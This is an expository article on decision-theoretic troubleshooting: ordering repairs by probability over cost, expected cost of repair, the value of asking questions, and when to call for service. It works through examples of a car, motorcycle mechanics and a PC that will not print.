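# Decision-theoretic troubleshooting: choosing repairs and questions to minimise expected cost

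## The troubleshooting problem and its expected cost

Decision-theoretic troubleshooting is the study of how to repair a device at the lowest expected cost when its fault is uncertain. The repairer can take two kinds of step. An action, such as replacing a cable or reinstalling a driver, has a cost and either fixes the problem or fails. A question, such as printing a test page or reading a fuel gauge, also has a cost and cannot fix anything, but the answer may change the probabilities of the faults. Costs can be measured in money, minutes or any other resource, as long as they all use the same unit.

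Researchers in several fields independently encountered problems of this form from the 1950s onwards (Lín, *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, 2013). The modern approach, which takes its probabilities from an explicit model of the device, owes much to work at Microsoft Research in the 1990s. Aalborg University and Hewlett-Packard later applied it to printers in a joint project.

### Repair and diagnosis

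Automated diagnosis traditionally aimed to explain the fault. The diagnostician gathered observations until only one cause remained or the diagnosis was firm enough to act on. Breese and Heckerman (2013), in *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, first published in 1996, argue instead that the primary aim is to repair the device and that diagnosis is only part of the job. Langseth and Jensen (2003), in *Decision theoretic troubleshooting of coherent systems*, make the same point about people with a broken printer, who have little interest in its design and stop troubleshooting as soon as it prints.

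The two goals can recommend different first steps. Suppose a device has exactly one of two faults, and both repairs always work. The likelier fault has probability 0.6 and costs 100 to repair, and the other has probability 0.4 and costs 10. Trying the repair for the likelier fault first has an expected cost of 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 104, while trying the cheaper repair first has an expected cost of 10 + 0.6 × 100 = 70. The goals can also disagree about tests. If two faults have the same remedy, a test that tells them apart improves the diagnosis but adds to the total cost without changing the repair.

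Ottosen (2012), in *Solutions and Heuristics for Troubleshooting with Dependent Actions and Conditional Costs*, finds a related difficulty in GeNIe, a diagnostic program from the University of Pittsburgh. GeNIe scores a question by how much it reduces uncertainty about the faults, in thousandths of a bit, and then subtracts the question's cost multiplied by a constant that the user picks. This constant is very hard to choose, because the user must decide how much information is worth a minute of time. Expected repair cost needs no such constant, because it values an answer by the time or money that the answer saves later. Ottosen also argues more generally for planning questions and repairs together. The strategies that mix them freely include every strategy that diagnoses first and repairs afterwards, so the cheapest mixed strategy can never cost more than the cheapest diagnose-first one,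 though it may be much harder to find.

### Strategies and their expected cost

A strategy is a plan that fixes the next step for every possible history of outcomes. It is natural to draw it as a tree. Each inner node is an action or a question, each branch below a node is one of its outcomes, and each leaf is an end of the session, where either the device works or the steps have run out. The expected cost of repair (ECR) of a strategy is its average total cost, with each possible course of events weighted by its probability. If P(ℓ) is the probability that a session ends at leaf ℓ, and t(ℓ) is the total cost of the steps on the way there, then

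ECR = Σ P(ℓ) · t(ℓ), summed over all leaves ℓ.

In a small example from Lín, a device has exactly one of three faults, with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼. Actions A1, A2 and A3 each repair the fault of the same number with certainty, and a question Q distinguishes fault 2 from fault 3. Every step costs 1. The strategy Lín draws starts with A1, asks Q if A1 fails, and then uses A2 or A3 to repair the fault Q identifies. Half of all sessions end after one step and the rest after three, so the ECR is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 3 = 2.

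Without questions, a strategy is a plain sequence of actions, and each action takes place only if all the earlier ones have failed. Writing Ci for the cost of the i-th action, the ECR becomes

ECR = C1 + C2 · P(A1 fails) + C3 · P(A1 and A2 fail) + … + Cn · P(A1, …, An−1 all fail).

For the sequence A1, A2, A3 this comes to 1 + ½ + ¼ = 1.75. The sum over leaves gives the same figure, ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 3. Ottosen proves that the two formulas always agree. They agree because each action's cost is included in the total of every leaf beyond it, and the probabilities of those leaves add up to the probability of reaching the action. Costs can be regrouped the same way in trees with questions, so the ECR is the sum, over all steps in the tree, of the step's cost times the probability of reaching it.

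The model must include a cost for sessions that end with the device still broken. Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse, in *Troubleshooting under Uncertainty* (1994), allow a service call, a last resort that has a fixed cost and is certain to solve the problem. Their example is a mechanic with a jet on the runway, who can replace the whole engine and send the faulty one to the shop. This cost can be added as a penalty at the leaves where every action has failed. Ottosen points out that in a model without questions, the penalty doesn't affect the choice of sequence, because the probability that all the actions fail is the same in any order. Treating the service call as another action is more flexible, because the troubleshooter can then make the call before trying everything else.

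### Rolling back a decision tree

A decision tree extends a strategy tree to show all plans instead of one, with an extra node wherever the troubleshooter has a choice. The standard way to find the plan with the lowest expected cost is to roll the decision tree back from its ends to its root, keeping the option with the lowest expected cost at each choice and passing that cost up the tree.

In Lín's example, once A1 has failed, faults 2 and 3 have probability ½ each. Asking Q and then performing the right action costs 2. Performing A2 at once, and A3 if that fails, has an expected cost of 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.5, so this is the better choice and the node gets the value 1.5. A strategy that starts with A1 therefore has an expected cost of 1 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75. Starting with A2 instead leaves the device broken with probability ¾, and fault 1 is then twice as likely as fault 3. The best continuation is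 A1 and, if necessary, A3, at an expected cost of 1⅓, for a total of 1 + ¾ × 1⅓ = 2. By symmetry, starting with A3 also costs 2. Starting with Q costs at least 2, because one action would still be needed even if the answer identified the fault perfectly. The root therefore gets the value 1.75, and the sequence of actions alone has a lower expected cost than the strategy that includes the question.

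Whether Q is worth asking depends on the costs. If A2 and A3 cost 5 each, then after A1 fails, the expected cost is 1 + 5 = 6 with the question and 5 + ½ × 5 = 7.5 with guessing, so Q is worth asking.

Rolling back the tree always finds the optimum, but the tree soon becomes too large to manage. Heckerman and colleagues draw one for two components and a single yes-or-no observation, which already has 12 endpoints. For five components and three observations, they put the number at nearly 340,000. Most of this growth comes from the observations. By the rules of their drawing, five components give 325 endpoints with no observations, 2,695 with one, 27,665 with two and 338,515 with three.

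Much of such a tree is repetition. If A1 and A2 have both failed, their order makes no difference, so Ottosen merges nodes that share the same evidence to solve each remaining problem only once. This helps a good deal, but the number of distinct states of knowledge still grows exponentially. Langseth and Jensen say a typical printer model has about 30 actions and 15 questions, so the actions alone have more than a billion possible sets of failures.

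### Where the probabilities come from during a session

Every calculation above needs probabilities that take account of what has happened so far, and a Bayesian network supplies them. This is a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows, which never form a loop, usually run from causes to effects. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of its parents, the variables with arrows into it. The product of all the tables is the joint distribution of the whole system. Leaving out arrows keeps the tables small. Langseth and Jensen give the example of a printer low on toner, which may print a faint page and may show an error message. A faint page makes the message more likely, but once we know the toner is low, the page doesn't change the message's probability, so the network needs no arrow between them. The usual network for a device with a single fault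 has one fault variable at the top, with an arrow to each action and each question. For ten faults and twenty yes-or-no steps, it needs about 210 numbers, while a full joint table would have more than ten million entries.

A failed action is itself evidence, and Bayes' rule turns it into new fault probabilities:

P(fault | action failed) = P(action fails | fault) · P(fault) / P(action fails).

When an action always cures its fault, as in Lín's example, a failure rules that fault out and the probabilities of the other faults rise in proportion, here from ¼ each to ½ each. Real repairs are less reliable. Langseth and Jensen consider printer owners, who may install a new network card incorrectly without noticing. If A1 cures fault 1 only 80 per cent of the time, it fails with probability ½ × 0.2 + ½ = 0.6. After a failure, fault 1 has probability 0.1 / 0.6 = 1/6, and faults 2 and 3 have probability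 5/12 each.

Observations complicate the model because a repair changes the device and can make earlier observations out of date. Suppose a fuel gauge reads empty and the driver fills the tank. The old reading no longer describes the gauge, but it is still evidence about whether the needle is stuck. Heckerman and colleagues represent this with two copies of the affected variables, one for before the repair and one for after, linked by a shared node for how the gauge responds to fuel (correctly, stuck on empty, stuck on not empty, or backwards). Because the doubled network takes a lot of computation, in practice they keep a single copy and, after each repair, discard every observation downstream of the repaired part.

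### What "hard" means

Vomlelová and Vomlel show in *Troubleshooting* that the general troubleshooting task is NP-hard. This means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, the large class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³ for n actions. Sorting the actions meets this condition because it takes roughly n log n steps, but trying every order of them does not. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe none exists. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so finding a strategy for a particular device may still be easy.

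When an optimal plan is too hard to compute, a polynomial-time algorithm may still guarantee a plan whose cost is within a fixed factor of the minimum. Such an algorithm approximates a problem within a factor of 2 if its answer never costs more than twice the minimum. If the best ECR for a device is $100, for example, the algorithm's plan has an ECR of at most $200. Some problems are hard even to approximate. A problem is NP-hard to approximate within a given factor if a polynomial-time algorithm with that guarantee could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

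### The assumptions of basic troubleshooting

Under a restrictive set of assumptions the hardness disappears, and sorting the actions by probability of success over cost gives the cheapest sequence. Lín and Ottosen state the assumptions in slightly different forms, which together come to this:

- The device is faulty at the start, and exactly one fault is present (the single-fault assumption).
- Each action addresses exactly one fault, and different actions address different faults (independent actions).
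- The cost of an action is constant, whatever came before it.
- There are no questions.
- After each action, a free and perfectly reliable test shows whether the device works.
- Repeating a failed action is useless.
- No step creates a new fault.
- Work continues until the device runs or no action is left.

Lín adds that the available actions are always enough to fix the fault, but concedes in a footnote that people often buy a new device before trying everything on the old one.

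Some of these assumptions are easier to accept than others. Langseth and Jensen defend the single-fault assumption for equipment in nearly continuous use, where a failure shows up quickly and two parts seldom fail at about the same time. Lightning and spilled coffee are exceptions, which they handle separately. Ottosen thinks it fair to assume that repeating a failed action is useless, as long as the person doing the work does not become more skilled during the session, which requires clear instructions. The assumption that no step creates a new fault suits trained technicians better than medicine, where a drug may cure one disease and cause another. Langseth and Jensen's printer software partly allows for clumsy users by raising the cost of actions that could do damage.

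Ottosen gives a good reason for assuming a perfect test, even though this looks like the strongest assumption on the list. Someone who cannot tell whether a problem has gone cannot tell whether there was one in the first place. It is harder to defend the assumption that the test has no cost, since restarting a large machine to see whether it runs can take longer than the repair. Each of the cases that follow changes one or more of the assumptions. For example, the troubleshooter can ask questions when a PC will not print, two printer repairs may fix the same fault, and the work needed to reach a part in a truck depends on what the mechanic has already removed.

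## A car that will not start, and the rule of probability over cost

A car that will not start fits the assumptions of basic troubleshooting fairly well. Usually only one part has failed, most repairs address a single part, and turning the key shows at once whether a repair has worked. Heckerman and colleagues built a Bayesian network for such a car. Its components include the spark plugs, starter, battery and fuel, as well as the fuel pump and fuel line, which the person doing the work cannot repair if they fail.

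A smaller example shows how the order of repairs matters. Suppose the car has exactly one of three faults, and each repair always fixes its own fault. The starter has failed with probability 0.55, and replacing it costs 40. The battery is flat with probability 0.40, and charging it costs 10. The tank is empty with probability 0.05, and filling it costs 5. A mechanic who tries the most likely fault first will replace the starter, then charge the battery, then fill the tank, at an expected cost of 40 + 0.45 × 10 + 0.05 × 5 = 44.75. A mechanic who tries the cheapest repair first reverses this order, at an expected cost of 5 + 0.95 × 10 + 0.55 × 40 = 36.50.

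The P-over-C rule does better than both. It orders actions from highest to lowest efficiency, which is the probability that an action fixes the problem divided by its cost. Charging the battery has an efficiency of 0.40 / 10 = 0.04, replacing the starter 0.55 / 40 = 0.01375, and filling the tank 0.05 / 5 = 0.01. The order battery, starter, fuel has an expected cost of 10 + 0.60 × 40 + 0.05 × 5 = 34.25, the lowest of the six possible orders.

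### Why sorting is enough

The proof compares two neighbouring actions, A and B, somewhere in a longer sequence. Let pA and pB be their probabilities of fixing the problem, as judged at the start, and CA and CB their costs. Let R be the probability that the device is still broken when the mechanic reaches the pair. The two possible orders then contribute the following amounts to the expected cost:

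A before B: R · CA + (R − pA) · CB

B before A: R · CB + (R − pB) · CA

Swapping A and B does not change the expected cost of the other steps. The earlier steps come before the swap, and the later ones are needed only if both A and B fail, which is equally likely in either order. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves pB · CA − pA · CB. A should come first exactly when this difference is negative, which means pA / CA is greater than pB / CB. R cancels out, so the rule holds wherever the pair is in the sequence.

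In the car example, the order battery, fuel, starter has an expected cost of 35.00. Swapping the last two repairs saves 0.55 × 5 − 0.05 × 40 = 0.75 and gives the optimal order. Any sequence that is out of order contains at least one such pair of neighbours, so it can be sorted by swaps that each lower the expected cost. Swapping two actions with equal efficiencies makes no difference. A sequence is therefore optimal if and only if its efficiencies never increase from one action to the next, as Ottosen and Jensen (2012) state in *The Cost of Troubleshooting Cost Clusters with Inside Information*.

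### What a failed repair changes

A failed repair is evidence, so it might seem that the mechanic should sort the remaining actions again after each one. Under the basic assumptions there is no need. If A and B address different faults and only one fault is present, then A always fails when B's fault is the real one. The probability that A fails and B would work is therefore just pB, and Bayes' rule gives

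P(B works | A failed) = pB / (1 − pA).

If action A fails, the probability of every remaining action is divided by 1 − pA. All the efficiencies therefore rise by the same factor, so their order does not change. When charging the battery fails to start the car, the probability of a bad starter rises from 0.55 to about 0.92 and that of an empty tank from 0.05 to about 0.08, so a bad starter is still eleven times as likely as an empty tank.

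The argument also covers actions that may fail to fix the fault they address. Suppose charging revives only half of all flat batteries, because the others are too old to hold a charge. Charging then has a success probability of 0.20 and an efficiency of 0.02, which still puts it first. If it fails, the probability of a starter fault becomes 0.55 / 0.80 = 0.6875 and that of an empty tank 0.05 / 0.80 = 0.0625, so their ratio is still eleven to one. The battery has the remaining 0.25, but no other action on the list addresses it. The argument would no longer hold if the list also included a new battery. A failed charge is evidence against a battery fault, so it makes a new battery less likely to work relative to a new starter, and the original order may no longer be right.

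### Machine shops, hidden objects and faulty radar

The rule is older than its use in troubleshooting. Smith (1956), in *Various optimizers for single-stage production*, solved an equivalent problem about scheduling jobs on one machine. Each job has a processing time and a weight for its importance, and the aim is to minimise the weighted sum of the completion times. The solution, described in *Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games* (2017), is to do the jobs in increasing order of processing time divided by weight. If the processing times are repair costs and the weights are success probabilities, a job's completion time is the total spent by the end of that repair, and the weighted sum is the expected cost.

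A year later, according to *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025), Bellman set a search version of the problem as an exercise in his book on dynamic programming. An object is hidden in one of several boxes, and each box takes a known time to search. The searcher should open the boxes in decreasing order of their probability of holding the object divided by their search time.

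Search theorists then allowed for looks that can miss the object. David Blackwell solved this problem, and Black (1965) found a short geometric proof in *Discrete Sequential Search*. Black plots the total cost so far on the horizontal axis and the probability of having found the object on the vertical axis. Each look adds a triangle whose base is the look's cost and whose height is its probability of success. The expected cost is the area of these triangles plus the space above them. Every plan with a finite expected cost contains the same triangles, so only the space above them depends on the order. That space is smallest when the steepest triangles, those with the highest ratio of probability to cost, come first.

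If a look in the right box misses the object with probability m, the n-th look in a box that holds the object with probability p finds it with probability p(1 − m)mⁿ⁻¹. This probability falls with each look, so the sorted plan never puts the third look in a box before the second. Always choosing the look with the highest current probability of success per unit of cost gives the same plan. In Lidbetter's example of two equally likely boxes, where a look costs 1 and misses half the time, one failed look lowers that box's probability to 1/3, so the searcher should try the other box next. The P-over-C rule can therefore still hold when repeating a failed action is useful, provided that each repeat has an independent chance of success.

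Lidbetter mainly studies a game in which an opponent chooses the hiding place to make the search as long as possible. When looks never miss, the opponent does best to make each box's probability proportional to its search time, which gives every box the same efficiency and every order the same expected cost. With the three costs in the car example, that expected cost is 43.18. A mechanic who knows the fault probabilities and sorts the repairs by probability over cost never faces a higher expected cost than this, whatever the probabilities are. A mechanic who knows nothing about the probabilities can guarantee the same expected cost by arranging the repairs in a circle, choosing the starting point at random with probability proportional to cost, and working round from there. Knowing the probabilities in the car example therefore lowers the expected cost that the mechanic can guarantee by about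 9, from 43.18 to 34.25.

Operations researchers were also applying these ideas to broken equipment. In *An Optimum Policy for Detecting a Fault in a Complex System* (1959), Gluss considered a system made of modules that each contain several parts. A hi-fi set with an amplifier, speakers and turntable is a simple example, but Gluss had a radar and missile system in mind. In one version of the problem, the repairer can test a whole module before testing its parts. In the other, there are no module tests, and switching between modules incurs a penalty. Gluss derived equations for the best policy in both versions but solved them only for the first.

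Kadane and Simon's 1975 technical report, *Optimal Detection Search*, unified two kinds of search. In the first, a single object is hidden in one of several boxes, which corresponds to a single fault. In the second, each box may independently contain a prize and the searcher needs only one, as when a mechanic phones several garages for a spare part. In both, the best order is to search the boxes with the highest ratio of probability to cost first.

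Their theory also allows rules about which steps must come before others. Suppose three actions cost 10 each and succeed with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the mechanic cannot perform the third until the first is done. The first action has the lowest efficiency by itself, but together with the third it has an efficiency of 0.7 / 20 = 0.035, which is higher than the second action's 0.03. The best order is therefore first, third, second, with an expected cost of 22, compared with 23 for starting with the second. *Optimal Strategies for a Class of Constrained Sequential Problems* (Kadane and Simon, 1977), the published version, proves that a strategy is optimal if and only if their algorithm can produce it. Ottosen and Jensen credit Kalagnanam and Henrion with bringing the method into troubleshooting about a decade later.

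### Inspecting a part before repairing it

A mechanic can often check a part before paying to replace it. Breese and Heckerman give each such part an inspection cost and a repair cost, and assume that inspection is reliable and that the mechanic immediately repairs a part that turns out to be faulty. If Ri is the probability of getting as far as part i without finding the fault, then

ECR = Σ (Ri · inspection costi + pi · repair costi).

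The order of the parts affects Ri but not the repair term, because exactly one part is faulty and the mechanic will eventually find it and pay for its repair. Comparing the expected cost before and after swapping two neighbouring parts then shows that the mechanic should inspect parts in decreasing order of the probability of being faulty divided by the inspection cost, however expensive they are to repair. If the mechanic cannot inspect a part, the same formula applies with its repair cost counted as the inspection cost and the repair that follows treated as free.

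The 1994 report by Heckerman and colleagues used a different ratio, dividing the probability of success by the expected cost of the whole step, which is the inspection cost plus the repair cost multiplied by the probability that the part is faulty. This ratio can give the wrong order. Suppose two parts, A and B, are equally likely to be the faulty one. A costs 10 to inspect and 100 to repair, while B costs 20 to inspect and nothing to repair. The older ratio is 0.5 / 60 for A and 0.5 / 20 for B, so it puts B first, at an expected cost of 20 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 75. Inspecting A first has an expected cost of 10 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 100 = 70. The older ratio ranks A too low because it includes A's repair cost, which the mechanic must pay in either order if A is faulty.

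Both versions assume that the mechanic inspects every part that can be inspected, which isn't always sensible. If a part is faulty with current probability q, inspecting it first costs, on average, the price of the inspection plus q times the price of the repair, while replacing it straight away costs the full repair. Inspection is therefore worthwhile only if it costs less than (1 − q) times the repair. For a part that is 90 per cent likely to be faulty, the inspection must cost less than a tenth of the repair. When only one possible culprit remains, q is 1 and inspection is never worthwhile.

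Skipping the last inspection can also change the best order. Suppose the fault is in one of two parts that are both expensive to replace. One has probability 0.9 and costs 10 to inspect, and the other has probability 0.1 and costs 5. If the mechanic must always see the fault before repairing it, inspecting the likelier part first costs 10.50 on average, compared with 14 for the other order. If the mechanic can deduce the fault instead, inspecting either part is enough, and it is better to inspect the unlikely one because that costs only 5. Kadane and Simon distinguish a "detection search", which has to find the object, from a "whereabouts search", which may also end with a correct guess. The P-over-C rule solves the detection search.

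### When to call for service

For a driver, the service call means phoning a garage. It always succeeds, so its efficiency in Heckerman and colleagues' planner is 1 divided by its cost. The planner chooses the call as soon as this exceeds the efficiency of every remaining step.

Following this greedy rule never means calling for service too late. If some repair has a higher efficiency than the service call, trying it first and calling only if it fails costs less on average than calling now. But following the rule can mean calling too early. Suppose there are two possible faults with probability 0.5 each, either repair costs 6, and service costs 10. Each repair has an efficiency of 0.5 / 6 ≈ 0.083, and the service call has 1 / 10 = 0.1, so under the greedy rule you call for service immediately, which costs 10. Trying the repairs one after the other costs 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 9 on average. The swapping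 proof doesn't apply here because a service call fixes every fault and so is not independent of the other actions.

In search theory, *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* (Ross, 1968) considers a searcher who opens boxes to find an object, earns a reward for finding it and may stop at any time. If the reward is the same for every box, the searcher should always either open a box with the highest ratio of probability to cost or stop. Avoiding a service call is such a reward, so in basic troubleshooting the mechanic can sort the repairs by this ratio, work out the expected cost of calling for service after none of them, after one, after two and so on, and choose the plan with the lowest expected cost. For the two faults above, these costs are 10, 11 and 9. A mechanic who looked only one repair ahead would call for service too soon, because the expected cost rises before it falls.

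Looking a fixed number of steps further ahead does not solve the problem in general. In a counterexample from Ross, the object is in box 1 with probability 0.4 and in box 2 with probability 0.6. Each look costs 50, the reward is 100, and a look in box 2 misses the object 35 per cent of the time when it is there. If we treat the reward as the cost of a service call, calling at once costs 100, and every plan with one or two looks has an expected cost above that. A searcher who plans two looks ahead will therefore call at once. But looking once in box 1 and then up to twice in box 2 before calling has an expected cost of 97.85.

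The rule can also fail when the mechanic can combine inspections with a service call, because the call saves the cost of the repair, which differs from part to part. Suppose service costs 100 and the mechanic can inspect either of two parts for 10. The first is faulty with probability 0.5 and costs 100 to repair. The second is faulty with probability 0.25 and costs 20 to repair. The remaining 0.25 is the probability of a fault that only the garage can fix. The first part has the highest ratio of probability to inspection cost, and starting with it gives an expected cost of 95. Inspecting only the second part before calling gives an expected cost of 90, because finding the first fault saves nothing when its repair costs as much as the service call. Ross shows that when rewards differ, the box with the highest ratio is either a best one to open first or not worth opening.

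### A thousand simulated failures

Heckerman and colleagues tested their planner on 1,000 simulated cars. The planner combined the older ratio for inspections with the greedy service rule, and could also make other observations, such as checking the headlights. For each case, the simulator set the engine not to start and then sampled the condition of the parts from the Bayesian network, so a car could have more than one fault. Whenever a planner chose a repair, the simulator set that part to normal and reported whether the car now started.

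The decision-theoretic planner spent $154 per car on average. A planner that took parts in a fixed order, starting with the lowest inspection cost and using repair cost to break ties, spent $298, and one that made repairs in random order spent $457. The average was $127 when the causes were known in advance, and no planner could be expected to do better. Uncertainty about the fault therefore added $27 per car for the decision-theoretic planner and $171 for the fixed order. The decision-theoretic planner's shortcuts cannot have cost much for this car, since even a perfect plan would have saved at most $27.

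The test favoured the planner because the simulator drew its cases from the same model that the planner used to choose its steps, as the report acknowledges. The planner's probabilities were therefore correct by construction, and the experiment does not show how quickly costs rise when the probabilities are wrong or when a real car has a fault that the model omits. The rival planners were also weak, since neither used probabilities. The experiment did not include a planner that sorted by efficiency without making extra observations, so we cannot tell how much of the saving came from the order of repairs.

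### The rule against experienced mechanics

An earlier study, *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (Kalagnanam and Henrion, 2013), which dates from 1988, made a more demanding comparison, between the rule and the practice of professional motorcycle mechanics. Kalagnanam and Henrion chose five common symptoms, each with four to six possible causes, and interviewed three mechanics. One declined to give any rules, saying that sights and sounds were enough to locate the fault. The other two described the order in which they would test the parts for each symptom, knowing that the aim was to find the fault as quickly as possible.

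Kalagnanam and Henrion also asked mechanics to estimate how likely each cause was and how many minutes it took to check. They used these estimates to work out the P-over-C order and compared its expected time with that of each mechanic's own order. The results, in minutes, were as follows.

| Symptom | Mechanic 1: own order | Mechanic 1: P-over-C | Mechanic 2: own order | Mechanic 2: P-over-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
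| Idles poorly because of the carburettor | 8 | 8 | 50 | 32 |
| Starts, then runs unevenly | 24 | 17 | 43 | 36 |
| Faulty charging system | 13.5 | 13.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Engine turns without a spark and will not start | 17.5 | 16.6 | 55 | 53 |
| Engine turns and has a spark but will not start | 18.5 | 9 | 26.5 | 25.2 |

The average saving was 16.5 per cent for the first mechanic and 12 per cent for the second, or about 14 per cent overall. The largest saving in minutes came from reordering the second mechanic's checks for poor idling. He gave an air leak a probability of 0.526, which made it the most likely cause, and the 15-minute check for it was as quick as any other. But he put that check third, after a 30-minute check for a clogged jet, which he thought was only a fifth as likely.

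These times were calculated, as nobody timed the mechanics at work. The calculation also scored both orders with the same estimates that produced the P-over-C order, so a mechanic's order could at best tie with it. The study can still show how large the gap is and whether it would survive errors in the estimates. The mechanics' time estimates differed by up to a factor of three, and they also disagreed about which causes were more likely, perhaps because dealerships see newer motorcycles than independent garages do. To test the effect of such errors, Kalagnanam and Henrion varied the true values around the estimates so that 70 per cent fell within a given factor in either direction. The P-over-C order kept its advantage up to a factor of about 2.5.

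Kalagnanam and Henrion then took the new sequences back to the two mechanics. Both agreed that the sequences were feasible, which suggests that the rule had not overlooked a practical constraint. The second mechanic was surprised by the difference but accepted, after an explanation, that the new order was faster. The first rejected it because he preferred to follow the causal path through the engine. The researchers also suggest that working mechanics may have a different aim, and that their habits may have evolved to make a job last as long as the customer will consider reasonable.

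## A PC that will not print, and when to look before repairing

When a PC will not print over an office network, the printer driver may be corrupt, a cable or port may be faulty, the network connection may be down, or someone may have switched off the printer. Trying the repairs one after another can take a long time, but asking whether a colleague can print is quick and may show which end of the connection to work on. Basic troubleshooting does not include such questions, but Breese and Heckerman include them in a model of printing from Windows 95.

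The model is a Bayesian network whose central variable is the printer's output, which is either normal or abnormal. A session starts with abnormal output, and all costs are in minutes. The user cannot directly inspect the driver files, the network connection, or the cable and port hardware. For example, reinstalling a driver from disk is easy, but telling whether the old one was corrupt is extremely difficult. To check these parts before repairing them, the user therefore has to observe something else that depends on them.

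### The value of a question

A question is useful if the answer lowers the expected cost of the repairs that follow. Its value is the size of this fall:

value of a question = ECR now − Σ P(answer) · ECR after that answer, summed over all answers.

The question is worth asking if its value is greater than its cost.

Suppose a PC has either a driver fault or a network fault, each with probability 0.5. The driver takes 15 minutes to repair and the network takes 10, and both repairs always work. Without asking any questions, the user should repair the network first, for an expected time of 10 + 0.5 × 15 = 17.5 minutes. If asking a colleague to try printing would show for certain which fault is present, the user would need only one repair, with an expected time of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 15 = 12.5 minutes. Asking therefore saves an average of 5 minutes of repair time, or 3 minutes overall if the question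 takes 2 minutes.

Information that doesn't change what the user does next has no value. In this example, starting with the network is best as long as the probability of a network fault is above 0.4. Suppose a less reliable question has two possible answers. One comes up 80 per cent of the time and lowers this probability to 0.45, and the other raises it to 0.7. The user will start with the network in either case. The expected time is 18.25 minutes after the first answer and 14.5 after the second, so the average is 0.8 × 18.25 + 0.2 × 14.5 = 17.5 minutes, the same as without the question.

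### The myopic rule

To find the true value of a question, we would have to plan every later question and repair as well, which brings back the huge decision tree. Breese and Heckerman avoid this by assuming that only repairs will follow the next question. Their rule works as follows:

1. Sort the repairs by probability over cost and compute the ECR of this sequence.
2. For each question, imagine each possible answer, update the fault probabilities, and sort the repairs again. The expected cost of the plan is the cost of the question plus the average ECR over the answers.
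3. Find the plan with the lowest expected cost and carry out only its first step, which is either a question or a repair.
4. If the device still doesn't work, update the probabilities and go back to step 1.

This takes little computation. With 15 yes-or-no questions, the troubleshooter evaluates one sequence of repairs for the current state of knowledge and one for each of the 30 possible answers, 31 in all. The rule is called myopic because each choice ignores the possibility of further questions. A session can still include many questions, because the troubleshooter applies the rule again after every step.

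Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, first published in 1991, point out that such a procedure values each question as if it were the last, even though the troubleshooter can ask more afterwards. The troubleshooter may therefore stop asking questions too soon, because two questions can be worth their combined cost even if neither is worth asking alone.

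For example, suppose the fault is in the PC with probability 0.8 and in the print server with probability 0.2, and either repair takes 60 minutes. Repairing the PC first takes an average of 60 + 0.2 × 60 = 72 minutes. We can also ask two questions, which take a minute each. The answer to each is "yes" with probability 0.75 if the server is at fault and 0.25 if the PC is. The two answers are independent once we know the fault.

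A single "yes" raises the probability of a server fault from 0.2 to about 0.43, but the PC is still the better place to start. Neither question therefore has any value alone, and asking one would raise the expected cost to 73 minutes, so the myopic rule starts with the PC. Two "yes" answers raise the probability to about 0.69, which makes the server the better place to start. The best plan is to ask one question, ask the other only if the first answer is "yes", and start with the server only if both answers are "yes". Its expected cost is 69.6 minutes. The myopic rule misses this plan because it never selects the first question, although it would select the second after a "yes".

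Krause and Guestrin (2014) explain in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* why this problem rules out a well-known guarantee for greedy selection. Many measures of information have diminishing returns, so an observation adds less when we have already made others. For such measures, choosing observations greedily achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible total. They prove that the value of information for decisions lacks this property, even in simple networks where the answers are independent once we know the fault. In the server example, the first question adds nothing and the second adds 3.75 minutes.

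Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton propose a partial remedy. If no single question is worth its cost, the troubleshooter ranks the questions by value minus cost and considers asking the top two together, then the top three, and so on. If any of these sets is worth its cost, the troubleshooter asks the top question and starts again. In the server example, asking both questions takes 2 minutes and saves 3.75, so the method recommends asking the first question. It can still miss good combinations, because it considers only sets from the top of the ranking.

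Twenty yes-or-no questions have more than a million possible patterns of answers. To avoid going through them all, the method converts each answer into a weight of evidence, the logarithm of how much more likely the answer is under one hypothesis than under the other. The weights of independent answers add up, and the sum of many weights approximately follows a normal distribution. A standard table then gives the chance that the evidence will be strong enough to change the decision.

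The myopic rule can also recommend a question too early, because it leaves out the option of trying a repair first and asking only if the repair fails. In the version of Lín's three-fault device where A1 and Q cost 1 and A2 and A3 cost 5 each, both answers to Q are equally likely if fault 1 is present. The three repairs alone have an expected cost of 4.75, and asking Q first reduces this to 4.5, so the rule recommends Q. But trying A1 first and asking Q only if A1 fails has an expected cost of 1 + ½ × (1 + 5) = 4, because A1 fixes the device half the time, which makes the question unnecessary.

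These examples show that the rule can fail, but not how much it costs in practice. In the test with 1,000 simulated cars, the planner used this rule and spent at most $27 more per car than a perfect plan would have. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton also cite a 1968 study by Gorry, in which choosing tests myopically did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease. Planning two steps ahead would solve both examples, but takes more computation.

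### Software agents that pay for tests

Two papers from 2026 apply the value of information to software agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Hwang and Won (2026), in *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution*, study an agent whose model of a machine is wrong about which inputs the machine accepts. Several corrections to the model usually fit everything the agent has observed. Hwang and Won keep all these corrections, give each a probability, and use the myopic rule to decide whether to test the machine before using it.

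The experiment used 24 simulated machines with two stages each and gave the agent 64 tasks per machine. For each task, the agent could try one of several settings or pay 8 for a backup that always worked. The language model GPT-6 Astra proposed one correction for each of the 48 stages, and 16 were completely right. The total cost was 9,227 when the agent relied on these proposals alone. It fell to 9,030, without any tests, when the agent gave the proposals half the probability and divided the other half equally among all the corrections that fitted. Tests at 0.25 each reduced the total further, to 8,323, but tests at 1 each saved almost nothing. When the agent also had to pay to reset the machine and prepare it for each test, it bought no tests for isolated tasks.

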